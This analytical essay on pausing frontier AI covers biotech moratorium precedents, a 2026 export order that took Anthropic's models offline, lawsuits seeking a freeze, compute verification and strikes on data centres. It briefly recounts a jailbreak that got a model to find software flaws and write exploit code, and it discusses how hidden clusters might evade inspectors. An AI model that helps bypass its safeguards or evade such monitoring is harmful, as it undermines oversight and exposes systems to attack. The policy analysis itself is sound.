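In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. The group feared that bacteria carrying such DNA might spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions, such as secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these precautions into rules in 1976 and relaxed them from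 1978 as the fears faded.

Harvard's plan for a secure laboratory for DNA research alarmed the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci. In July 1976 the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, which it later extended. A board of residents, most of them without scientific training, questioned experts on both sides and recommended letting the work go ahead with a few precautions beyond the federal ones. The council wrote these precautions into a local law in February 1977. In a few months, the residents had learned enough to make a sensible decision about a technical risk. Their task was easier than Congress's would be with superintelligence, because they had draft safety rules to judge and could let the work begin under supervision.

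Laws on cloning followed the announcement of Dolly the sheep in 1997. President Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans, and California soon banned the practice, but Congress never passed a national ban. Britain's Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 made placing a cloned embryo in a woman a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Scientists could still clone embryos for research under licence. A law that forbids superintelligence but allows other AI research would be similar. The cloning ban is easier to apply, because a doctor knows when she is implanting an embryo, while a developer may not know whether the system being built will be superintelligent.

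Gain-of-function research gives a germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, often to learn how a pandemic might begin. In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. This pause at first affected 21 projects, but NIH later let ten continue. The pause ended when the government adopted a new process for reviewing proposals. Privately funded and foreign laboratories could continue such work during the pause.

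President Trump issued a broader order in May 2025. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern", and suspended such funding in the United States until the White House produced a new policy. A researcher who broke the rules could lose access to federal life-science grants for up to five years. The White House missed its own 120-day deadline for the policy, which prolonged the suspension, and the Sanders-Casar pause could be prolonged in the same way.

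### Why scientists complied

Most of these limits needed little force to work. In the 1970s only a few laboratories had the skill to do the riskiest DNA experiments, and their staff knew one another. Frontier training is similarly concentrated because it requires enormous clusters of chips, but research on better algorithms is much more widely spread.

Public money made compliance easier still. An agency that pays for an experiment can stop it by withholding the next grant, and American courts give the government wide freedom to decide what to fund. The funding pauses are therefore little evidence of whether the government may forbid research it does not fund. Frontier companies fund their research from sales and investment, so to stop it a government would have to prohibit it directly.

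Professional consent was equally important in 1974, when the people asking for a pause were leaders of the field who would have to stop their own work. AI has some of this consent, as the July staff letter and the Statement on Superintelligence show. But many experts think the danger is exaggerated, and the letter asked only for the tools for slowing down. Even broad agreement can fail if one person rejects it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, although most of his profession considered this irresponsible. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

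Frontier AI differs from these precedents most in its commercial value. Hardly anyone could make money from cloning a human being, and DNA research had little commercial value when Berg wrote his letter. Scientists' discipline weakened once DNA research became valuable. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA before NIH had certified it as safe. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version. AI companies already earn billions of dollars from frontier models, and each expects to lose customers if it stops while its rivals continue.

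The DNA pause also lasted less than a year, and scientists could test their precautions on weakened bacteria before trying anything more dangerous. Yudkowsky wants researchers to stop for perhaps thirty years, and he doubts that tests on weaker systems would show whether a superintelligence was safe. No successful moratorium on biological research imposed such heavy restrictions on people with so much money to lose. Companies facing such a ban would have strong reason to challenge it in court.

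## Restraint under existing powers: the 2026 export order and the lawsuits

A government can restrain AI without passing a new law if an existing law gives it enough power. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under its export-control powers. Within five hours, the company had switched off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide, and they stayed off for about 18 days. In November, four non-profit groups asked a California court to use a state law on unfair business practices to stop five companies from building AI more capable than what they already had.

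### How a letter switched off two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which the company says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was for the public and had much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, which only a few trusted organizations could use, for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the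 same day.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said the administration spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. In Herrera and Nolan's account, the company could also have fixed the jailbreak. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was minor and that other models could do the same things. Officials did not change their position and later described the controls as a last resort, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

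The letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any "foreign person", in the United States or abroad. The term covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. Disobeying the letter could have brought criminal penalties.

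The government's reasons were not entirely clear. Kim (2026) reported in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* that the letter cited a risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, but officials described their own evidence of it only verbally. A source told Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that officials also suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos. All of these reasons could be true, but they call for different remedies. Better safeguards would address a jailbreak, while Anthropic could have cut off a suspect customer,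 as it had recently done with a foreign telecoms company at the government's request.

### Whether the law allowed it

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Before this order, it had never used one to cut off all foreigners worldwide.

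Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. The second ground fits the order badly, since a risk from Chinese military intelligence does not obviously justify requiring a licence for an accountant in Canada.

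It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. A customer sends a question to Anthropic's computers and receives an answer, but not the model's weights. Under the regulations, a company can "export" technology inside the United States by releasing it to a foreigner. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, said in 2016 that potential access is not a release. Commerce could answer that foreigners might copy the model's abilities through distillation. But the rule on releases inside the country does not cover object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS also treated remote use of software as not being an export. In January the House passed a bill to bring some remote access under export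 control, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Legal opinion was divided. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the authority plausible, especially for the weights and perhaps for answers that would help foreign hackers. He wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, which covered the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The sceptics seem to have the better argument on remote access, though judges often defer to the government on national security.

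No court has settled whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond the statute. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the judge probably had no order left to cancel.

### How the order ended

On 26 June the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

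By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had argued in *AI #173* that nobody could really fix the jailbreak, because a model that can repair insecure code must be able to find its flaws. Blocking this one technique does not solve that problem, and it makes the classifier refuse more harmless programming requests.

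The evidence suggests that the shutdown did little for public safety. In Anthropic's tests, every other model it tried could write the same demonstration code, including the older and much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also thought the government had overstated the threat. The shutdown also meant that organizations using Mythos 5 to protect their systems lost access to it.

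The settlement did give the government Anthropic's promises of computing power for tests, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks and earlier access to powerful new models. These promises may prove more valuable than the new classifier.

### Whether the order was fair

Officials had a reasonable argument for acting quickly. If the jailbreak had been as serious as they believed, criminals could have used it that weekend. Ordinary rule-making takes months, and a public warning would have told attackers what to look for. Anthropic could restore access later, whereas nobody can reverse a successful attack on a hospital. These reasons could justify acting on incomplete evidence for a few days, but they are a weaker excuse for leaving the order in place after security experts had examined the evidence.

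The order did badly on the test of public rules. The government had published nothing to warn developers that a jailbreak could lead to a shutdown. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that an executive order of 2 June had even said it created no mandatory licensing for AI models. An unnamed official told Axios that the government would expect to approve any model at Mythos's level or above, but companies cannot plan around a remark to a reporter.

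A proportionate order would have gone no further than the danger required. Commerce could have required Anthropic to block the technique within a few days, or restricted access from the countries it was worried about. It could also have exempted the company's foreign staff from the start, since Anthropic might have needed some of them to repair the safeguards.

The government never published its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and did not have to. Two Democratic and two Republican House members had asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether Commerce had skipped a consultation process that the 2018 Act requires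 for emerging technologies.

Publishing the reasons would have been especially useful because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of its models, and had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the export controls as proof that he had been right to cut ties with the company. This does not show that Commerce acted out of spite, but outsiders could not rule it out without seeing the evidence.

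The order was also subject to little independent review. The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for court review of federal agencies, so a company is mostly limited to arguing that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers. The order had no end date. The letter withdrawing it lets Commerce reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises, and does not guarantee notice or a hearing.

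Congress could keep emergency orders fast and remove much of their unfairness by making them expire. When a federal judge issues a restraining order without hearing the other side, it normally lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under a similar rule, Commerce would have had to justify its order to a judge by 26 June, the day it began to relax the controls.

The episode probably affected other companies too. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Companies can still refuse to take part in the voluntary process, but Kessler said they now know that BIS has tools to limit a model's distribution if they do not follow it.

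### Which existing powers reach research

The June order restricted release much more than research. Anthropic's American employees could legally have kept using both models to help design the next ones. Export controls affect research inside a laboratory mainly through its foreign staff, because showing them controlled technology counts as exporting it. Strict controls could seriously slow a company that depends on foreign researchers, but they would do so by excluding those researchers, regardless of how dangerous the work was.

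The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions involving foreigners. The government has used it to stop American companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. It does not allow controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. A president could perhaps use IEEPA to cut off an American company's foreign customers or investors, but it is a poor basis for stopping the company from running an experiment at home.

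The Defense Production Act can give the government more control over AI labs' research, as long as Congress keeps renewing it. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used it to make companies report any training run above 10^26 operations, a requirement that ended when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The Act also lets the president put defence orders first and allocate scarce materials, so an aggressive administration might try to divert chips from a training run. But Congress wrote the Act to increase production for national defence. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized the seizure. Judges would probably be just as doubtful if a president used a production law to forbid research.

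| Power | Effect on release | Effect on research inside an American laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Can stop transfers of weights abroad; power over remote access is disputed | Can exclude foreign staff from controlled technology |
| IEEPA | Can block some dealings with foreigners | Very little, unless foreigners are involved |
| Defense Production Act | Little direct effect | Can require information; power to stop a training run is doubtful |

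None of these laws clearly allows the president to forbid an American company with American staff to train a more capable model. A ban or a compulsory waiting period would almost certainly need a new law.

### The lawsuit against five companies

Some campaigners have asked judges to act in the meantime. On 12 November, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, CBS News reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

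The suit relies on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which forbids unfair competition, including business practices that break other laws. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of violating state policies on the safe development of frontier AI, on public nuisances and on unauthorized access to computers. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community. The plaintiffs cite the Hugging Face attack and a California law that prevents a developer from escaping liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously.

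They also quote the companies' own warnings. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of AI going very badly. Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements make it awkward for the companies to tell a court that the danger is imaginary, but a judge would still need evidence that the next model is likely to cause serious harm.

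The plaintiffs want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* describes this as a halt long enough for safety measures to catch up, which would make it a pause. No ruling had emerged by early December.

### Whether a judge could order a freeze

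The plaintiffs must first show standing, the right to bring the case. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under section 17200 only if they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' group whose staff had spent time fighting an insurer's policy. The court required that the spending serve the group's existing mission and be separate from the lawsuit. Public Citizen, a consumer group with many other campaigns, may find it easier to show a diversion than the Alliance for Secure AI, which already worked on AI.

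A harder problem is whether a judge should make this decision at all. California courts sometimes refuse to apply section 17200 when doing so would mean setting complex economic policy, as an appeals court did in a 2001 dispute over how health insurers pay hospitals. The companies can also point out that California's legislature has already addressed frontier AI with SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not stop them from building stronger models. The plaintiffs can fairly reply that, under a ruling by the state's Supreme Court, section 17200 can still apply to conduct the legislature did not forbid.

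The freeze would also be hard to supervise. If a new model were better at mathematics but worse at translation, the judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable". A company needs to know the answer before it trains the model, since disobeying an injunction can lead to heavy fines. Holding each company at its present level would benefit whichever was ahead. The order would not bind competitors outside the case, and the companies would probably also object on free-speech grounds.

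A narrower order would fit the evidence better. A judge could require the companies to isolate their models properly during tests and let outsiders check that they had done so. That would address the break-ins that have already happened, and the judge wouldn't have to estimate the risk of extinction. If the case gets far enough, the plaintiffs could force the companies to hand over internal documents about those incidents, even if they never win an injunction.

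State governments are bringing similar lawsuits, and they can usually enforce consumer-protection laws without showing that they lost money themselves. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In October eight more states sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They also want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Florida's request is easier to carry out, because a judge can check whether an outside overseer is in place, while nobody yet has a reliable test for alignment with human values.

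## Whether a limit could be enforced, at home and between states

A court order or an Act of Congress restrains a company only if officials can tell when the company disobeys. A limit that covers several countries is harder to run, because each government will also want to check that the others are obeying, which arms-control specialists call verification. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help with verification, from rewards for whistleblowers to software that reads a company's code. Scher warns that some are not ready to use and others may turn out to be undesirable.

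### What inspectors could watch

Large groups of chips are the easiest to find. One H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as a small city. Scher and colleagues think such sites are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than some home chargers for electric cars.

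Inspectors would also have to learn what the chips were doing, since a data center running a model for customers looks much like one training a new model. They could measure power use and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Chips that securely reported their own use would make inspections less intrusive. In 2025, Scher and colleagues expected this technology to take another two to five years to develop.

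Inspectors could also monitor the people who matter to frontier research. Scher estimates that they number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to interview. He also wants governments to pay whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The history of biological weapons supports his case for informants. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff after signing the 1972 treaty against such weapons, and Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

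Small experiments are much harder to detect. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large one, so a hidden team would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas worked at scale. If inspectors checked the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods, the team could not run these larger tests in a supervised data centre and would need a large secret one. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

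Enforcement at home is easier because the government already knows who the frontier companies are. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power station since 1978, and an AI agency could do the same at a laboratory. An automated system could scan a company's code and alert the inspectors only when it found a likely breach, which would protect most trade secrets. The company could try to evade detection, though, and the inspectors would have to make sure the system scanned all the code.

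Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that slowing AI down requires largely the same monitoring as stopping it. That is true if the government wants to be very sure that everyone is complying. A ban meant to prevent extinction needs that certainty, because it can't allow any cheating that matters. A waiting period for a handful of American companies could begin with less monitoring, because the government could accept some cheating at first.

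### How long sixteen chips would take

MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep up to sixteen H100s without supervision, and would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the treaty uses for counting. Training software rarely keeps chips fully busy, so suppose it achieves 40% of that speed:

16 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second

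10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years.

The draft's own figure is two years, because it assumes 50% utilization and lower-precision arithmetic, which the chip does twice as fast. Either way, cheating on this scale would be pointless today, because after years of work the offender would have a model weaker than many that anyone can already download.

Better algorithms change this. Barnett reports estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 60 each year. The table shows how long the same sixteen chips would need to match what 10^24 operations can produce now:

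| Start of training | If the compute needed falls threefold a year | If it falls tenfold | If it falls sixtyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| In 1 year | 20 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| In 2 years | 7 months | 18 days | 12 hours |
| In 3 years | 10 weeks | 2 days | 12 minutes |

Nobody should expect the highest rate to last for three years, but even the lowest one rewards patience. An offender who waits t years before starting will finish after

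t + 5 ÷ 3^t years.

The offender would finish soonest by waiting about 1.6 years and then training for eleven months. This would take about two and a half years in total, half as long as if it had started training at once.

That is why MIRI's draft also restricts research into better training methods. Scher guesses that making such research a crime would cut the effort going into frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its present level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion from the threefold rate, thirty years at a tenth of the pace would still cut the compute needed by a factor of 27, and the five-year run would take ten weeks. After thirty years at a hundredth of the pace, it would still take more than three and a half years. A ban as long as the one Yudkowsky wants could hold at the slower pace, but at the faster one inspectors would eventually have to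 look for much smaller clusters. Progress would probably slow by less than this, since Yudkowsky himself argues that the speed of research is not proportional to the number of researchers.

Offenders could also link many small clusters over the internet. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unsupervised clusters, or asking internet providers to look for unusual data traffic, though a skilled offender might disguise that traffic.

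### When AI does the research

A secret project now needs both chips and rare experts, but once AI can do the experts' work, the project will need only chips. No colleague will then notice that a well-known scientist has disappeared, and no team member will defect. Trained AI systems are also easy to run and copy. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but Barnett points out that a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, so no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

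Inspecting an AI agent's research raises fewer legal and moral objections than inspecting a scientist's, because a government that reads everything she types invades her privacy. Data centres could screen requests for forbidden research, much as companies already screen requests for help with weapons, and could run only models on an approved list. Scher notes that the nearest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record.

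Barnett concludes that governments should preserve their ability to restrain AI even if they don't yet want to use it, for example by tracking chips. The advice makes sense for anyone who thinks the danger might be real, because records of who owns the chips impose little burden compared with a ban and are hard to reconstruct later. Controls on research may come too late, given how much AI already contributes to it.

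### Whether a ban needs a worldwide tyranny

*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay by the AI researcher Nora Belrose, argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would make permanent worldwide tyranny too likely. Proposals from supporters of a halt give this worry some basis. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes measures to track AI researchers' locations and employers and to monitor their computers. Scher accepts that a government could misuse some of his own measures to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research.

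Yudkowsky replies that governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a world dictatorship. He writes in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on this, despite hating each other, because neither expected to do well in a nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, on their book's website, that a ban imposed today would not have to be very invasive, since frontier AI still needs huge numbers of specialized chips.

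The comparison with nuclear weapons works fairly well for large data centres, but less well for nearly everything else that a ban would have to control. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors can weigh what a country has. An algorithm may be only a few pages long, so it can be emailed, or a scientist who has read it can carry the idea across a border in her head.

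AI chips also have far more civilian uses than plutonium. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were promised help with civilian nuclear power, but few businesses want to own a reactor. Millions of people use AI, and the chips that serve them could train a forbidden model with different software. Inspectors enforcing a ban would therefore have to work inside an ordinary and growing industry. The strongest countries would also have to give up more than they did under the nuclear treaty. That treaty let five states keep their weapons while the rest promised not to build any, whereas a ban would require the United States and China to stop work on the technology in which they lead.

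Governments can monitor chips instead of monitoring everyone only as long as dangerous training requires thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. The tyranny objection is therefore weak against a limit lasting a few years but much stronger against one lasting decades, unless the research controls work extremely well.

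National courts could prevent some abuse. The US Supreme Court held in *New York v. Burger* (1987) that officials may inspect certain closely regulated businesses, in that case a junkyard, without a warrant. Congress could try to extend this treatment to large data centres, but it would be much less likely to succeed with a laptop in a researcher's home, where the Fourth Amendment normally requires a warrant. Researchers in China could not count on similar protection. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher prefer an internationally coordinated halt to one that the United States imposes after winning the AI race, because the latter would give one government power over everyone else. But even a coordinated halt could leave each government free to mistreat its own scientists.

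### Whether a strike on a data centre would be lawful

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. But the Security Council may authorize force to deal with a threat to international peace, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs.

Suppose a country outside the treaty fills a building with 20,000 chips and starts a training run that the treaty forbids. The treaty does not bind that country, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties an agreement creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. MIRI's draft allows military force against such a project as a last resort, but that permission would not make a strike lawful, because Article 103 of the UN Charter puts duties under the Charter above those in any other agreement.

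Self-defence is a weak justification for a strike too, because training a model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers think a state may act first if an attack is imminent. They often cite the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that will last for months, and may produce nothing dangerous, does not meet that test. Supporters of a strike could answer that defence might be impossible once a superintelligence exists, but any government could make a similar argument about a rival's new weapon.

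The Security Council offers the best legal route. It could declare the training run a threat to the peace, order the country to stop and, if it refused, authorize force. The Council has made rules for the whole world before. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, whichever treaties it has signed. An order on AI would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto. Even if the United States and China both wanted it, Russia, Britain or France could block it. An order would also be no use against a permanent member or one of its close allies.

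The UN Charter's ban on threats is also a problem for Yudkowsky, who wants governments to say in advance exactly what they would destroy. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. Without the Security Council's approval, the clear warning he thinks would prevent a war would probably be illegal.

An unlawful strike might still be morally defensible. An independent commission called NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which the UN Security Council had not authorized, "illegal but legitimate". Supporters of a strike on a data centre could make the same claim, but they would be relying on a forecast, whereas NATO was responding to violence that had already begun.

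### What happened after the strikes on Iraq and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly complete French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israel said it had acted in self-defence to stop Iraq from building a bomb. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. Israel, which did not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had bombed a country that did. Yudkowsky cites the raid as a precedent, but it shows only that a state can carry out such a strike without starting a large war, and legally it counts against his position.

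Historians also disagree about whether the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor worked. Defenders of the attack say that Iraq would otherwise have had plutonium for a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a more determined programme in secret. That programme enriched uranium instead, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

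In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of them, including an enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". According to a leaked early American intelligence assessment, the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Before the attack Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and afterward international inspectors could not confirm where it was. In July Iran suspended its cooperation with them.

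A data centre would be easier to destroy than Fordow, because it needs a great deal of power and cooling and usually stands above ground. Replacing the chips could take a long time if the main producers refused to sell more. But the owner might have copied the model elsewhere beforehand, and a one-terabyte file is much easier to hide than 440 kilograms of uranium. The researchers would also keep what they had learned. A strike might end inspections, as it did in Iran, and persuade the government to build its next data centre underground. A strike would be most useful before a dangerous model existed, when the evidence that one was coming would be weakest.

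### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might restrain one another without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a theory called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes "mutual assured destruction", the idea that two nuclear powers will not attack each other because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes the world, because AI projects are easy enough to sabotage. They want states to make clear how they would escalate, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

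Unlike a treaty, deterrence needs no trust and no signature, but it depends on rivals knowing how far a project has got. It is harder for anyone outside a laboratory to tell that an AI has begun to improve itself than to spot incoming missiles on radar. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, objected that self-improving AI research is too vague a line for deterrence and might come too late for anyone to respond. States would then have to act on suspicion, and each would have a reason to strike early.

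Sabotage may also achieve too little. If it delayed the target by three months, the attacker would have to keep repeating it while the target improved its defences and spread its work across more sites. Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that deterrence only has to make the project seem not worth the trouble. That reply is more convincing for an expensive cluster of 100,000 chips than for research that AI systems can do on a few hundred.

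Another drawback of covert sabotage is that it is hard to predict or avoid, while Yudkowsky says that being predictable and avoidable is what separates lawful force from banditry. Verification would help, because if states declared their data centres and let inspectors in, each would know what the others were doing and have less reason to attack out of fear. Scher and colleagues add that chips gathered in declared sites are easier to disable, so a government planning to cheat would know that others could stop it quickly.

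### The risk of nuclear war

The disagreement over strikes is strongest when the target has nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky would accept some risk of nuclear retaliation to strike a data centre in North Korea, because he thinks leaving it alone could kill everyone. His critics say this reasoning makes sense only to someone nearly certain of extinction, and that governments would be reckless to act on it.

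A rough calculation suggests that the answer depends as much on the target as on the danger from AI. Suppose a strike has a chance n of starting a nuclear war that kills D people, and lowers the chance of human extinction by r. Counting only people now alive, it saves more lives than it costs if

r × 8.3 billion > n × D.

If a strike on a small nuclear power's data centre carried a 20% chance of a war that kills 10 million people, it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by only 0.024 percentage points. If a strike on a large one carried a 5% chance of a war that kills 5 billion, many of them through famine, the reduction would have to be at least 3 points. With these invented numbers, someone who puts the danger from the data centre at 1% could favour the first strike but would have to reject the second. The critics are therefore wrong that near-certainty is always necessary, but Yudkowsky's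 willingness to risk war does not extend easily from North Korea to China or Russia.

The calculation overstates the case for a strike in one respect. If the project resumes two years later in a bunker, r, the amount by which the strike itself reduces the danger, may be close to zero. The intelligence may also be wrong. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to remove weapons that did not exist. Satellite pictures cannot show whether chips are training a superintelligence or forecasting the weather.

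Enforcing a limit on the United States or China by force is barely conceivable. A worldwide limit would therefore require both countries to want it, and any use of force would be reserved for weaker countries.

### Whether Washington and Beijing could agree

ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* recommends conditional agreements, in which no country has to stop until the others do. This removes the fear of stopping alone, but it lets any country whose participation is required hold up the rest. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, never have. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon in this century, and the treaty's network of sensors detected its tests. An AI agreement might also do some good before it became binding,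 if its members had begun to build ways to check on one another.

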